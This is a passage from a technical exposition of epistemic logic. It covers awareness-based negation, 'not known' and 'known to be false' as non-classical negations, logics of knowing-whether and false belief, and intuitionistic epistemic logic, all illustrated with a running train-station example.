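3. If she is aware of being aware of p, she is aware of p. The converse may fail: someone who dreams of flowers perceives them, but usually doesn't notice that she is perceiving.
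4. She is aware of believing p exactly when she is aware of being aware of p.

Some familiar laws then hold and others fail.

| Law | Holds? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ~ₐp → ¬p | yes | An awareness-based denial includes an ordinary one |
| ~ₐ¬p → p | yes | ¬p is false, so p is true |
| ~ₐ~ₐp → p | yes | The agent is aware of p, so only the truth of p can make ~ₐp false |
| p → ¬~ₐp | yes | p is not false |
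| p → ~ₐ~ₐp | no | p may be true without the agent being aware of it |

Excluded middle also fails in the form p ∨ ~ₐp, since neither p nor ~ₐp is true when p is false and the agent has never thought of it. Explosion still holds, because p and ~ₐp together entail the ordinary contradiction p ∧ ¬p. So awareness-based strong negation is paracomplete but not paraconsistent. It is also sensitive to wording, even between logically equivalent sentences. If the train isn't running and Mira has never heard of kangaroos, ~ₐp is true when p is "the train is running" but not when p is "the train is running, and kangaroos hop or they don't".

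### Four kinds of implication

"If p then q" amounts to "not both p and not-q", which contains two negations. Choosing between ¬ and ~ₐ for each negation gives four implications. Huang and Kwast show that these implications differ in how much awareness they include.

| Implication | Built as | Amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ¬(p ∧ ¬q) | p → q |
| Weak | ¬(p ∧ ~ₐq) | p → (q ∨ ¬Aq) |
| Semi-strong | ~ₐ(p ∧ ¬q) | (p → q) ∧ Ap ∧ Aq |
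| Strong | ~ₐ(p ∧ ~ₐq) | (p → q) ∧ Ap ∧ Aq ∧ AAq |

For the last two they adopt the right-hand column as the definition. They also tighten explicit belief. On Fagin and Halpern's definition, an agent can explicitly believe p and yet be unaware of it in some world she leaves in. Huang and Kwast therefore require her to be aware not just of p but of believing p:

Ep ↔ Bp ∧ ABp.

(This doesn't remove the case they complain of, because it still restricts only her awareness at the actual world.)

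Explicit belief is provably closed under semi-strong implication. If an agent explicitly believes both p and the semi-strong implication from p to q, the agent also explicitly believes q.

1. Ep and ES (assumption)
2. Bp and BS (from 1, by the definition of E)
3. Bq (from 2, since S includes p → q and implicit belief is closed under implication)
4. ABS (from 1, by the definition of E)
5. AS (from 4, by condition 4 and then condition 3)
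6. AAq (from 5, by condition 2, since Aq is one of the parts of S)
7. ABq (from 6, by condition 4)
8. Eq (from 3 and 7)

The proof for strong implication is similar. With ordinary implication, line 6 is no longer available. The agent still ends up aware of q, but she need not be aware that she is aware of it, so she may fail to believe q explicitly in the new sense. Fagin and Halpern's definition doesn't require that second level of awareness, so under it the four conditions make explicit belief closed under ordinary implication. The tighter definition therefore avoids omniscience here. The implications that restore closure do so because the agent's premise already includes the claim that she is aware of q.

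Their example is a child in the rain, with "aware" meaning "perceives". Let p be "it is raining".

| Consequence q | The child | Implication from p to q | What the child believes about q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground is wet | perceives it, and notices perceiving it | strong | explicit belief |
| The air is more humid | perceives it without noticing | semi-strong | explicit belief only in Fagin and Halpern's sense |
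| Relative humidity is about 70 per cent | can't perceive it | ordinary | implicit belief |

The middle row is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to a child who explicitly believes the semi-strong implication. By lines 4 to 6, this child can't explicitly believe it because she isn't aware of perceiving the humidity. The example also assumes that she implicitly believes all three implications. If "rain makes the air more humid" is true but she doesn't rule out a world where it is false, she need not believe anything about humidity.

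### Being aware of a claim that is false

Awareness-based strong negation doesn't express what Tom knows when he reads "cancelled". At w3, before Mira has looked at anything, the train isn't running and she is wondering whether it is, so ~ₐp is true of her even though she doesn't know that p is false. It is also true of Tom, who does know that p is false, and of Mira with the broken app, who believes that the train *is* running. ~ₐp doesn't capture knowledge because it depends only on truth and awareness, and not on the evidence that separates Tom from Mira.

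Another problem is that ~ₐp can become true when the agent has learned nothing about whether p is true. For someone at home who hasn't thought about the 9.15, ~ₐp is false, but it becomes true when we ask her whether the train is running. To say that she knows it isn't running, we still need K¬p, plus awareness if we mean explicit knowledge.

Awareness sets have problems of their own. Huang and Kwast report that Konolige (1986), in *What Awareness Isn't*, argued that logical omniscience comes from using possible worlds to analyse belief, and that we should rethink their use. He also suggested two ways a reasoner might use an awareness set. She can use it as a *filter*, discarding conclusions after she has derived everything that follows from her beliefs, which saves her no work. Or she can use it as a *derivator*, not pursuing any line of reasoning that needs a sentence outside the set. Huang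 and Kwast reply that awareness is a psychological notion, which can combine attention, prejudice and limits on reasoning, and that real beliefs depend on such things. Even if they are right, this doesn't tell us which sentences belong in the set. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, address this by computing awareness from the agent's stored beliefs.

Huang and Kwast themselves describe a case of belief without awareness. A reader who finds "the rabbit is an *Oryctolagus cuniculus*" in a zoology book may believe it on the author's word without any idea what the Latin name means.

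### Having the answer in mind but not the steps

The difference between Konolige's two uses of awareness matters when the agent has a conclusion in mind but not the steps that lead to it. In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (Kubono and Tojo 2025), two students take a geometry exam that asks whether angle x is 30 degrees. Both have learned the facts they need, but only student a has them all in mind. Student b isn't thinking of the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles, so she never works out that two angles in the figure add up to 60 degrees and can't answer.

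Under Fagin and Halpern's definition, the student still knows the answer. She knows it implicitly because it follows from things she has learned, and she is aware of it because the exam question mentions it. The definition requires her to be aware of the conclusion, but not of the steps that lead to it.

Kubono and Tojo repair this by letting lack of awareness blur worlds together. Two worlds look the same to an agent if they differ only in claims she is unaware of. Explicit knowledge then requires awareness of p, and p must also be true in every world that the agent can reach by any chain of links, whether these come from missing information or from missing awareness. Three worlds are enough for the exam:

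- In w, the actual world, the two angles add up to 60 degrees and x is 30.
- In v, the two angles don't add up to 60 degrees, but x is still 30.
- In u, x isn't 30.

Student b can't tell w from v, because they differ only in the step she isn't thinking of. Neither student could tell v from u. So b's chain runs from w through v to u, where the answer is wrong, and she doesn't explicitly know that x is 30. Student a can tell w from v, so she has no such chain.

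In this logic, explicit knowledge implies implicit knowledge and awareness, but the two together don't imply explicit knowledge unless the agent is aware of everything. Negative introspection holds only for claims the agent is aware of. If she is aware of p but doesn't explicitly know it, she explicitly knows that she doesn't. No agent explicitly knows that she is unaware of a particular claim (KU introspection). The logic doesn't cover a chess player who knows the rules perfectly but overlooks a checkmate, since she may be aware of every relevant claim and still not search far enough.

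## Can "not known" work as a negation of its own?

Huang and Kwast made a second negation by adding awareness to ¬. Other logicians combine ¬ with K instead. They treat ¬K ("it is not known that") and K¬ ("it is known to be false that") as single negation connectives and ask which laws of negation each one obeys. Axiom T, which says that whatever is known is true, is enough to settle whether each obeys excluded middle and explosion.

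With "not known" in place of "not", excluded middle becomes p ∨ ¬Kp, which always holds. If Kp is true, then p is true by axiom T; otherwise ¬Kp is true. Explosion fails because p and ¬Kp can both be true, for example when the train is running and Mira doesn't know it. So "not known" is a paraconsistent negation.

"Known to be false" has the opposite properties. By T, p and K¬p are never true together, so explosion holds. But p ∨ K¬p is false when the train is cancelled and Mira hasn't heard, so "known to be false" is a paracomplete negation.

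### The laws each connective obeys

Classical negation cancels itself when doubled. In S5, where agents have both kinds of introspection, neither of these connectives does. Two uses of "not known" amount to knowledge, ¬K¬Kp ↔ Kp:

1. Kp → ¬K¬Kp (from T, since K¬Kp implies ¬Kp)
2. ¬K¬Kp → Kp (axiom 5, ¬Kp → K¬Kp, turned round)

Two uses of "known to be false" amount to "possible, for all the agent knows", K¬K¬p ↔ ¬K¬p:

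1. K¬K¬p → ¬K¬p (from T)
2. ¬K¬p → K¬K¬p (axiom 5, applied to ¬p)

Applying "not known" to p twice gives something stronger than p, and applying "known to be false" twice gives something weaker. Applying either connective three times is equivalent to applying it once. In the table, N stands for the connective at the top of each column, and the logic is S5.

| Law | N is "not known" (¬K) | N is "known to be false" (K¬) |
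|---|---|---|
| Excluded middle: p ∨ Np | holds | fails |
| Explosion: p and Np entail everything | fails | holds |
| Adding a double negation: p → NNp | fails | holds |
| Removing a double negation: NNp → p | holds | fails |
| De Morgan: N(p ∧ q) → Np ∨ Nq | holds | fails |
| De Morgan: Np ∨ Nq → N(p ∧ q) | holds | holds |
| De Morgan: N(p ∨ q) → Np ∧ Nq | holds | holds |
| De Morgan: Np ∧ Nq → N(p ∨ q) | fails | holds |
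| Contraposition: if p entails q, then Nq entails Np | holds | holds |

One example refutes both of the De Morgan laws that fail. Mira knows that her train leaves from platform 1 or platform 2, but she doesn't know that it leaves from 1, and she doesn't know that it leaves from 2. She also knows that it doesn't leave from both, but she can't rule out either platform.

De Groot, Marcos and Stefanes (2025), in *Intrinsic and relative characterization results for logics with negative modalities*, call a connective "diamond-minus" if it obeys the De Morgan laws in the middle column and "box-minus" if it obeys those in the right-hand column. Their standard example of a box-minus negation is intuitionistic negation, which Gödel's translation into modal logic renders as K¬.

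The double negation laws fail for agents who lack negative introspection. In Stalnaker's system, a double "not known" (¬K¬Kp) is equivalent to belief (Bp). It does not imply p, because beliefs may be false, as Mira's belief is at w3, where the app is broken.

In fact the familiar axioms for K can be written as laws about "not known", as Marcos (2005), in *Nearly Every Normal Modal Logic Is Paranormal*, shows:

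- Axiom T is excluded middle, p ∨ ¬Kp.
- Symmetry, the condition that if x leaves y open then y leaves x open, corresponds to the removal of double negations, ¬K¬Kp → p.
- Axiom 5 is explosion for claims that already begin with "not known": ¬Kp and ¬K¬Kp together entail everything.

So Hintikka and Stalnaker, who reject axiom 5, are in effect denying that ¬Kp and ¬K¬Kp contradict each other.

### From impossibility to "S5 is paraconsistent"

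Most of this work concerns necessity (□) and possibility (◇), but □ has the same truth clause as K, so the results carry over. "Impossible" (□¬) corresponds to "known to be false", and "not necessary" (¬□, or equivalently ◇¬) to "not known". Impossibility has the longer history as a basic notion. Marcos points out that C. I. Lewis took it as his only primitive one-place modal operator in 1918, in the book that revived modal logic. Krister Segerberg remarked in 1982 that non-necessity seems to have less intuitive significance than impossibility, although in theory the two are on a par.

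Dimiter Vakarelov studied both as negations in the 1970s but did not publish the work until 1989. Došen's *Negative Modal Operators in Intuitionistic Logic* (1984) added them to intuitionistic logic. His models have two relations between worlds, one for the intuitionistic connectives and one for the modal operators. In one of his systems, impossibility is equivalent to intuitionistic negation.

In 2002, Jean-Yves Béziau claimed that S5 is itself a paraconsistent logic. His argument is the one given above for "not known". If we read ◇¬ as a negation, then a claim and its negation don't entail everything, since p → (◇¬p → q) is not a theorem. Avron and Zamansky build on this in *A Paraconsistent View on B and S5*, where they treat S5 and the weaker logic B, which has T and symmetry, in the same way. Avron and Lahav also build on it in *A Simple Cut-Free System for a Paraconsistent Logic Equivalent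 to S5*, where they obtain a proof system for such a logic by weakening only the two negation rules of a standard system for classical logic.

Marcos defines both ¬ and K from a single "not known" connective, so replacing them with it loses no expressive power. Since q → q is always known in these models, "not known (q → q)" is always false. "If p, then not known (q → q)" is therefore true exactly when p is false, which makes it the classical negation of p. Applying this negation to "not known p" gives Kp. If "known to be false" is the only negation, "if p, then p is known to be false" expresses that p is false. This relies on T, which ensures that K¬p is false whenever p is true. Without T, no formula built from "and", "or", "if" and K¬ can express that p is false.

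The logic is paraconsistent only in a limited sense, because classical negation is still definable and a contradiction formed with it still entails everything. Reading ¬K as a negation does not help Mira when she trusts both the board and the loudspeaker, because she then believes both p and ¬p. The pair that ¬K allows, p and ¬Kp, is ordinary ignorance. Nobody can know such a pair, because ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp) is a theorem by the argument behind Fitch's proof. This theorem is the law of non-contradiction for "not known".

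Extra assumptions can make each connective behave classically for a particular claim. De Groot and colleagues call the operators that express these assumptions restoration connectives. For "not known" the assumption is p → Kp, that p is known if it is true, and under it p and ¬Kp contradict each other. This assumption is reasonable for someone standing in front of a working departure board. Its denial, p ∧ ¬Kp, means that p is an unknown truth. For "known to be false" the assumption is ¬p → K¬p, that p is known to be false if it is false, and it restores excluded middle.

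### Which negation decides?

Omori (2025), in *Is S5 Paraconsistent?*, points out that by Béziau's reasoning one could also use □¬ ("necessarily not") and conclude that S5 is paracomplete and not paraconsistent. To defend Béziau's claim, one needs a reason to prefer "possibly not" to "necessarily not".

Marcos classifies a logic relative to a negation, so he doesn't have to choose. He first requires the connective to be a "decent" negation, which means it must not make every claim true, make every claim false, or leave every claim as it was. The same must hold when it is applied to its own results, any number of times. The logic is then paraconsistent with respect to that negation if a claim and its negation are both true at some world where not everything is true. It is paracomplete if both are false at some world where not everything is false. A logic that is both is *paranormal*. S5 counts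 as paranormal because it is paraconsistent with respect to ¬□ and paracomplete with respect to □¬.

Nearly every standard modal logic passes this test, as the title of Marcos's paper says. The exceptions are logics that prove p → □p. When □ is read as knowledge, this formula becomes p → Kp, which also followed from equating "not known" with "known to be false".

Omori asks more. He calls a logic paraconsistent only if explosion fails for both ◇¬ and □¬, and paracomplete only if excluded middle fails for both. Any logic with Kp → p then fails both tests:

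1. K¬p → ¬p (axiom T, applied to ¬p)
2. p → (K¬p → q) (from 1, since p and ¬p entail q)
3. p ∨ ¬Kp (axiom T, rewritten)

Line 2 is explosion for "known to be false", so the logic is not paraconsistent. Line 3 is excluded middle for "not known", so the logic is not paracomplete either. Omori also proves that a modal negation explodes exactly when it implies classical negation. "Known to be false" therefore explodes, because K¬p implies ¬p, but "not known" does not explode, because ¬Kp doesn't imply ¬p.

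Logics of belief pass both tests because they lack T, the axiom that rules out false beliefs. Suppose Mira's beliefs are consistent, and let p be "the train is running". If the train is running but she believes it is cancelled, then p, ¬Bp and B¬p are all true, so explosion fails for both "not believed" and "believed to be false". If the train is cancelled but she believes it is running, then all three are false, so excluded middle fails for both.

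Omori then looks for logics that don't require a choice between the two negations. In one, □ and ◇ are equivalent. For belief, this describes the agent from the first section who considers exactly one world possible and so has an opinion on everything. For her, "not believed" and "believed to be false" coincide, and this single negation obeys all the De Morgan laws but neither excluded middle nor explosion. This logic still leaves a choice, because □□¬, □□□¬ and so on are also candidates for negation and need not be equivalent.

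The two criteria agree on every theorem and differ only in what they call a logic that contains several negations. For knowledge, Marcos's relative version is more informative. S5 is neither paraconsistent nor paracomplete by Omori's definitions, but that description leaves out the fact that ¬K and K¬ fail different laws.

### The weakest logic of this kind

Some of the table may depend on the idealisation that agents know the consequences of what they know. *From Non-normality to Paranormality* (Jain, 2026) removes that idealisation by studying **E**, the smallest classical modal logic. E is classical logic plus one rule for K: if two claims are provably equivalent, the agent knows both or neither. An agent in E may know "p and q" without knowing p.

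Kripke models can't represent such an agent, so Jain uses *neighbourhood models*. Each world has a list of sets of worlds, and Kp is true at a world if the set of worlds where p is true is on that world's list. A model with worlds w, s and t, where the list at w contains just {w, s} and {s, t}, refutes all four laws.

| Where p is true | At w: p | ¬Kp | K¬p | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only at w | true | true | true | explosion, for both connectives |
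| at s and t | false | false | false | excluded middle, for both connectives |

In the upper row, {w} is not on the list, so p is not known. {s, t} is on the list, so ¬p is "known" although it is false. In the lower row, p is "known" although it is false. So E is paraconsistent and paracomplete by Omori's definitions as well as by Marcos's.

The same mistakes refuted the four laws for belief, so the failures come from the absence of T, not the weakness of E. Jain notes that K, the basic logic of Kripke models, doesn't restore explosion or excluded middle for either connective. Adding T (Kp → p) to E restores excluded middle for "not known" and explosion for "known to be false", by the three lines above.

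What E loses by being weak is contraposition and the De Morgan laws. "p and q" entails p, but "p is not known" no longer entails that "p and q" is not known. All four De Morgan implications fail too, for both connectives. They come back in stages:

| Addition to E | What returns |
|---|---|
| Whoever knows "p and q" knows both parts | Contraposition, and the two De Morgan laws that hold in both columns of the S5 table |
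| Whoever knows both parts knows "p and q" | The remaining De Morgan law for conjunction for ¬K, and for disjunction for K¬ |

Contraposition matters because some logicians treat it as a defining property of negation. De Groot and colleagues expect it of the modal negations they study, and E's two connectives don't satisfy it. Jain instead relies on Marcos's test for decency, which both connectives pass.

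### Starting from ignorance

Another group of logics drops K and takes one of its combinations with negation as basic. The question is then how much the language can still express. In the table, "without T" means that K behaves like belief.

| Basic operator | Stands for | Kp, given T | Kp, without T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows whether (Kw) | Kp ∨ K¬p | p ∧ Kw p | not definable |
| Is ignorant whether | ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p | p, and not ignorant whether p | not definable |
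| Unknown truth (●) | p ∧ ¬Kp | p ∧ ¬●p | not definable |
| False belief (W) | Bp ∧ ¬p | not definable, as W is never true | not definable |

*Beyond knowing that* (Wang, 2016) reports Hintikka's view that a question is a request to be brought to know the answer. If Mira asks the yes-or-no question "Is the 9.15 running?", she wants to know whether it is (Kw p), whatever the answer. Wang also notes that "believe" never takes such a question, so we can't say that Mira "believes whether" the train is running. The logical operator still makes sense for belief, where it means that she has an opinion on the matter. In a logic with more than two truth values, "true in all the remaining worlds or false in all of them" may not be equivalent to "the same value in all of them". *Non-contingency in a paraconsistent setting* (2024) studies the operator in such a logic.

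*Knowing Whether* (Fan, Wang and van Ditmarsch 2013) gives practical cases, such as a conference organiser who needs to know whether each invited speaker is coming, whatever the answer. Kw is convenient for this purpose, but by design it doesn't distinguish Kp from K¬p, since Kw p and Kw ¬p are equivalent. If T holds, the truth value of p determines which one is the case: p ∧ Kw p gives Kp, and ¬p ∧ Kw p gives K¬p. Without T, it doesn't. If one person considers only a single p-world possible and another considers only a single ¬p-world possible, both have an opinion on every question, so every Kw claim is true of both, although the first believes p and the second believes ¬p.

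Fan and colleagues found a way round this for an agent who is ignorant about at least one thing. Such an agent knows that p is false exactly when there is some claim r for which

Kw p ∧ Kw(p → r) ∧ ¬Kw r.

Let p be "the train is running" and r be "it is raining at Tom's destination". Suppose Tom has read "cancelled" and has no idea whether r. He knows whether p, and he also knows whether "if p then r", which is true because p is false. If he had read "running" instead, "if p then r" would have the same truth value as r at every world he left open, so he could know whether "if p then r" only by knowing whether r. Someone who is told which questions Tom can answer, but not his answers, can therefore work out that he knows the train is cancelled.

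This doesn't define K¬p by a single formula, because a suitable r may differ from case to case, and no r is suitable for an agent who is ignorant of nothing. Fan and colleagues call it definability "in a different technical sense". It still guided their proof that their axioms for Kw are complete, meaning that every valid formula is provable. Van der Hoek and Lomuscio had axiomatised the equivalent logic of ignorance for models with no conditions on the relation, and had suggested that it would be hard to do the same with conditions. Part of the difficulty is that no set of Kw formulas corresponds to reflexivity, transitivity or symmetry, whereas with K, the formula Kp → p corresponds to reflexivity.

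The unknown-truth operator began as something else. Marcos (2005), in *Logics of Essence and Accident*, used it for things that happen, but only by chance. Replace "necessary" with "known" and an accidental truth becomes an unknown one. Fan (2020), in *Notes on neighborhood semantics for logics of unknown truths and false beliefs*, compares it with the false-belief operator and finds that neither can express the other. The reason is simple. Whether ●p holds depends on the agent's attitude to p only if p is true, and whether Wp holds depends on it only if p is false. Together they cover both cases, so they recover belief completely:

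Bp ↔ Wp ∨ (p ∧ ¬●p).

A belief is either a false belief or a truth that is not unbelieved. *Bimodal logics with contingency and accident* (2018) pairs unknown truth with ignorance-whether rather than with false belief. If the agent's beliefs are consistent, that pair can express false belief too. For example, if the train is cancelled and Mira has an opinion on whether it is running but doesn't believe that it is cancelled, she must believe that it is running.

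Fan's logic has a theorem that if you have a false belief about a plain fact and someone truthfully tells you so, you still have the belief afterwards. Suppose Mira wrongly believes that the train is running, and someone tells her "you are wrong that the train is running". The announcement removes every possible world where it is false. The train runs in every world Mira considers possible, so the announcement is false in all of them and she is left with none. She therefore believes everything, including that the train is running. An actual traveller would change her mind, but this kind of update only removes worlds and can't bring back the ones she had wrongly excluded.

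### Axioms for being wrong

Steinsvold introduced the logic with W as its only modal operator and axiomatised it for several classes of models. He left open the case of models that satisfy axiom 4, which for belief is Bp → BBp. That formula can't be written with W alone, and for some years nobody found a substitute.

Fan found one in *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance*, starting from another case of near-definability:

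Wq → (Bp ↔ W(p ∧ q)).

If Mira wrongly believes q, her false beliefs determine everything she believes, because she believes any p exactly when she wrongly believes "p and q". If she believes p, she also believes "p and q", which is false because q is. Conversely, if she wrongly believes "p and q", she believes p. At w3, for example, she wrongly believes that the train is running, so she believes that it leaves from platform 4 exactly when she wrongly believes that it is running and leaves from platform 4.

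This lets Fan translate axiom 4 step by step:

1. Wq → (Bp → B(Wr → Bp)) (a consequence of Bp → BBp)
2. Wq → (W(p ∧ q) → W((Wr → Bp) ∧ q)) (from 1, replacing both outer uses of B with the help of q)
3. Wq → (W(p ∧ q) → W((Wr → W(p ∧ r)) ∧ q)) (from 2, replacing the last B with the help of r)

The extra claim r is needed because the innermost Bp concerns what Mira believes at the worlds she considers possible. She may no longer be wrong about q at those worlds, so another false belief has to replace the one about q.

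Line 3 is the new axiom. The other axioms and rules, which were already enough for models without conditions, state that false beliefs are false, that the conjunction of two false beliefs is a false belief, and that a false consequence of a false belief is a false belief. Fan proves completeness with a model whose worlds are maximal consistent sets of formulas. If a set contains some Wq, the agent's beliefs there are all the p for which the set contains W(p ∧ q), and Fan links the set to every set that contains all of these beliefs. If a set contains no false belief, Fan links it only to itself. Steinsvold had defined the links using only the false beliefs, and the proof for transitive models doesn't work with those links.

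The same translation applied to axiom 5 for belief, ¬Bp → B¬Bp, gives a complete system for agents with negative introspection. The axiom for positive introspection is provable in that system but not in the corresponding logic of B. With T added, the logic reduces to the single extra axiom ¬Wp, because an agent whose beliefs are always true is never wrong.

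## What does "not known" mean if truth means proof?

In the logics so far, the 9.15 either runs or does not, whatever anyone has found out. Intuitionistic logic drops this assumption. It grew out of the work of L. E. J. Brouwer, who saw mathematics as a mental activity, so that a claim is true only if someone has constructed a proof of it. In the first section, the law ¬Kp → K¬p implied that everyone knows every truth. When truth means proof, the law becomes a harmless theorem, because "not" is much stronger in intuitionistic logic.

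### Truth as proof

The standard account of the connectives takes its name from Brouwer, Arend Heyting and Andrey Kolmogorov. It explains each connective by what counts as a proof:

- A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of A or a proof of B.
- A proof of A → B is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- Nothing is a proof of ⊥, which stands for an absurdity such as 0 = 1.

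Intuitionistic negation, ¬ᵢA, abbreviates A → ⊥. To prove ¬ᵢA, one shows that any proof of A would lead to an absurdity. In the ancient proof that no fraction squares to 2, for example, one assumes that such a fraction exists and derives a contradiction.

Excluded middle, A ∨ ¬ᵢA, is not a law, because for an unsettled conjecture nobody has either a proof or a refutation. Nor is ¬ᵢ¬ᵢA → A, since an argument that nobody can refute A need not contain a proof of A. Three laws that do hold will be useful below:

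- A → ¬ᵢ¬ᵢA: nobody can refute a claim that has a proof.
- If A → B, then ¬ᵢB → ¬ᵢA (contraposition).
- ¬ᵢ¬ᵢ¬ᵢA ↔ ¬ᵢA: three negations amount to one.

Kurt Gödel expressed the reading of truth as proof in classical modal logic. He used S4, the logic with axioms K, T and 4, and read its box □ as "it is provable that". His translation puts a box in front of ⊥, every basic claim and every implication. *Intuitionistic and Constructive Modal Logics for Classical Modal Logicians* (Sato 2026) states the central theorem that a formula is an intuitionistic law exactly when its translation is a theorem of S4.

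1. ¬ᵢp, which abbreviates p → ⊥
2. □(□p → □⊥) (the translation of 1)
3. □¬□p (from 2, since □⊥ is false by axiom T)

So ¬ᵢp means that it is provable that p is not provable. The weaker ¬□p, "p is not provable", is not the translation of any intuitionistic formula, because every translated formula implies that it is provable, and in S4 ¬□p does not imply □¬□p.

That missing implication is axiom 5, negative introspection for provability. If we add it, "not provable" and "provably not provable" are equivalent, so intuitionistic negation differs from plain "not provable" only because provability lacks negative introspection. With axiom 5, the translation of excluded middle, □p ∨ □¬□p, also becomes a theorem. Sato lists S5 among the logics that capture classical logic under Gödel's translation.

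### Knowledge as verification

*Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (Artemov and Protopopescu 2016) adds a knowledge operator K to this account and defines a proof of KA as "conclusive evidence of verification that A has a proof". A verification is evidence conclusive enough for practical purposes. Every proof is a verification, but a verification need not contain a proof.

Their clearest example is the *zero-knowledge protocol* from cryptography. Suppose Tom has proved a theorem A and wants to convince Mira of it without revealing the proof. He answers a series of random challenges that he could hardly meet without a proof. After enough rounds, Mira has verified that A has a proof, but she has learned nothing that would let her write one down.

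Suppose your wallet is gone and someone has cut open the pocket of your backpack. You know that somebody stole the wallet, but you don't know who. An intuitionistic proof of "somebody stole it" has to name a person and prove that this person did it, so you don't have one. Similarly, many mathematicians know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true but could not prove it.

These cases count against KA → A, the axiom T that separated knowledge from belief in classical logic. Read intuitionistically, it promises a general method for turning any proof that A has been verified into a proof of A. Nobody has such a method, and the zero-knowledge protocol is designed to prevent one. Artemov and Protopopescu replace T with a weaker principle and add the converse, which classical logics of knowledge reject:

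| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | K(A → B) → (KA → KB) | Axiom K, as in classical logics of knowledge |
| Co-reflection | A → KA | Whatever has a proof is known |
| Weak factivity | KA → ¬ᵢ¬ᵢA | Nobody can refute what is known |

They defend co-reflection by arguing that anyone who has a proof of A can check it, and the check proves that A has a proof. Adding distribution and co-reflection to intuitionistic logic gives IEL⁻, in which K stands for belief. Adding weak factivity as well gives IEL, the logic of knowledge. In IEL, knowledge lies between proof and classical truth, since A implies KA and KA implies ¬ᵢ¬ᵢA. The formula ¬ᵢ¬ᵢA can stand for classical truth because Valery Glivenko proved that a formula is a law of classical propositional logic exactly when its double negation is an intuitionistic law.

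Weak factivity is equivalent to a much simpler condition, that the agent's beliefs are consistent (K⊥ → ⊥). It implies this condition because ¬ᵢ¬ᵢ⊥ implies ⊥. Li (2026), in *The Failure of the Uniform Interpolation Property of Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic IEL*, gives a short proof of the converse:

1. KA and ¬ᵢA (assumption)
2. K¬ᵢA (from 1, by co-reflection)
3. K⊥ (from 1 and 2, by distribution, since ¬ᵢA is A → ⊥)
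4. ⊥ (from 3, by consistency)
5. KA → ¬ᵢ¬ᵢA (from 1 to 4)

In classical logic, consistent beliefs can still be false, as Mira's belief was when her app failed. When truth means proof, an agent with consistent beliefs cannot believe A after someone has refuted it, because the agent would also believe the refutation. IEL therefore does not separate knowledge from provably consistent belief.

IEL⁻ allows mistaken beliefs. Artemov and Protopopescu's example is the European belief that all swans are white, which all the available evidence supported until Europeans reached Australia. But an agent in IEL⁻ can't give up a belief. In their model, once black swans appear, the agent still believes that all swans are white, and by lines 1 to 3 above she then believes ⊥ and everything else.

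### Unknown, refuted and known to be false

In IEL, the formulas ¬ᵢKA, ¬ᵢA and K¬ᵢA are all equivalent. Half of the proof needs only co-reflection and so also holds for belief:

1. A → KA (co-reflection)
2. ¬ᵢKA → ¬ᵢA (from 1, by contraposition)
3. ¬ᵢA → K¬ᵢA (co-reflection, applied to ¬ᵢA)
4. ¬ᵢKA → K¬ᵢA (from 2 and 3)

The other half needs weak factivity:

5. K¬ᵢA → ¬ᵢ¬ᵢ¬ᵢA (weak factivity, applied to ¬ᵢA)
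6. K¬ᵢA → ¬ᵢA (from 5, since three negations amount to one)
7. ¬ᵢ¬ᵢ¬ᵢA → ¬ᵢKA (weak factivity, by contraposition)
8. ¬ᵢA → ¬ᵢKA (from 7, again because three negations amount to one)

By lines 2, 3, 6 and 8, each of the three formulas implies the others. Lines 6 and 8 fail in IEL⁻ because an agent with inconsistent beliefs believes claims that have been refuted and believes that proven claims are refuted.

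Line 4 is the law that, together with axiom T, made p and Kp equivalent in the first section. In IEL, p → Kp is an axiom, but p and Kp are not equivalent because IEL lacks T. Mira can know Tom's theorem even if it isn't true in the intuitionistic sense.

Another theorem, ¬ᵢ(¬ᵢKA ∧ ¬ᵢK¬ᵢA), means that no claim is both unverifiable and irrefutable. Artemov and Protopopescu prove it using weak factivity, but co-reflection is enough:

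1. ¬ᵢKA ∧ ¬ᵢK¬ᵢA (assumption)
2. ¬ᵢA ∧ ¬ᵢ¬ᵢA (from 1, by contraposing co-reflection for A and for ¬ᵢA)
3. ⊥ (from 2)

The formula ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p, which expresses not knowing whether p when negation is classical, is a contradiction in IEL, where negation is intuitionistic. IEL also contains negative introspection, the principle that Hintikka and Stalnaker rejected, because ¬ᵢKA → K¬ᵢKA is an instance of co-reflection. Neither result means that agents are never ignorant or always notice their ignorance, because ¬ᵢKA does not mean that the agent is ignorant of A.

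### Known without proof, and not known yet

Models of IEL show what ¬ᵢKA means. Their states are stages of information, not complete ways things could be. A claim is true at a state if someone has proved it by then. As inquiry moves to later states, nothing already proved is lost. The negation ¬ᵢA is true at a state if A is not true there or at any later state.

Each state u also has a set E(u) of states at which an audit might take place, and KA is true at u if A is true at every state in E(u). The set has to meet three conditions:

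- It contains only u and states later than u. Whatever is true at u is true at all of these, which gives co-reflection.
- It never gains members as inquiry moves on, so knowledge is never lost.
- It is not empty, which gives weak factivity. IEL⁻ drops this condition.

The following models need only two states. State 1 is today and state 2 is the day Tom publishes his proof of p, so p is true only at state 2. The models differ only in where an audit might take place from state 1. From state 2, an audit can take place only at state 2.

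| Situation at state 1 | E(1) | p | Kp | ¬ᵢKp | K¬ᵢp | ¬ᵢ¬ᵢp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom has convinced Mira by the protocol | {2} | not true | true | not true | not true | true |
| Tom has shown nothing to anyone | {1, 2} | not true | not true | not true | not true | true |

Artemov and Protopopescu use the model in the upper row to show that KA → A is not a theorem. In it, Mira knows p, but p does not yet have a published proof. In the lower row, p fails at state 1, which is in E(1), so Mira does not know p today. But ¬ᵢKp is not true today either, because it requires that she never comes to know p, and she will know it at state 2. So ¬ᵢKp means "nobody can ever verify p". The lower row also shows that KA and ¬ᵢ¬ᵢA are not equivalent, since ¬ᵢ¬ᵢp is true today and Kp is not.

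No formula of IEL can express that Mira does not know p *yet*. Every formula that is true at state 1 stays true at state 2, but "Mira does not know p" is true at state 1 and false at state 2. IEL therefore cannot express the ordinary ignorance that ¬Kp expressed in the first section. For example, ¬ᵢKp does not describe Mira at the station before she reads the board, because she will learn p when she reads it.

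### Objections to the axioms

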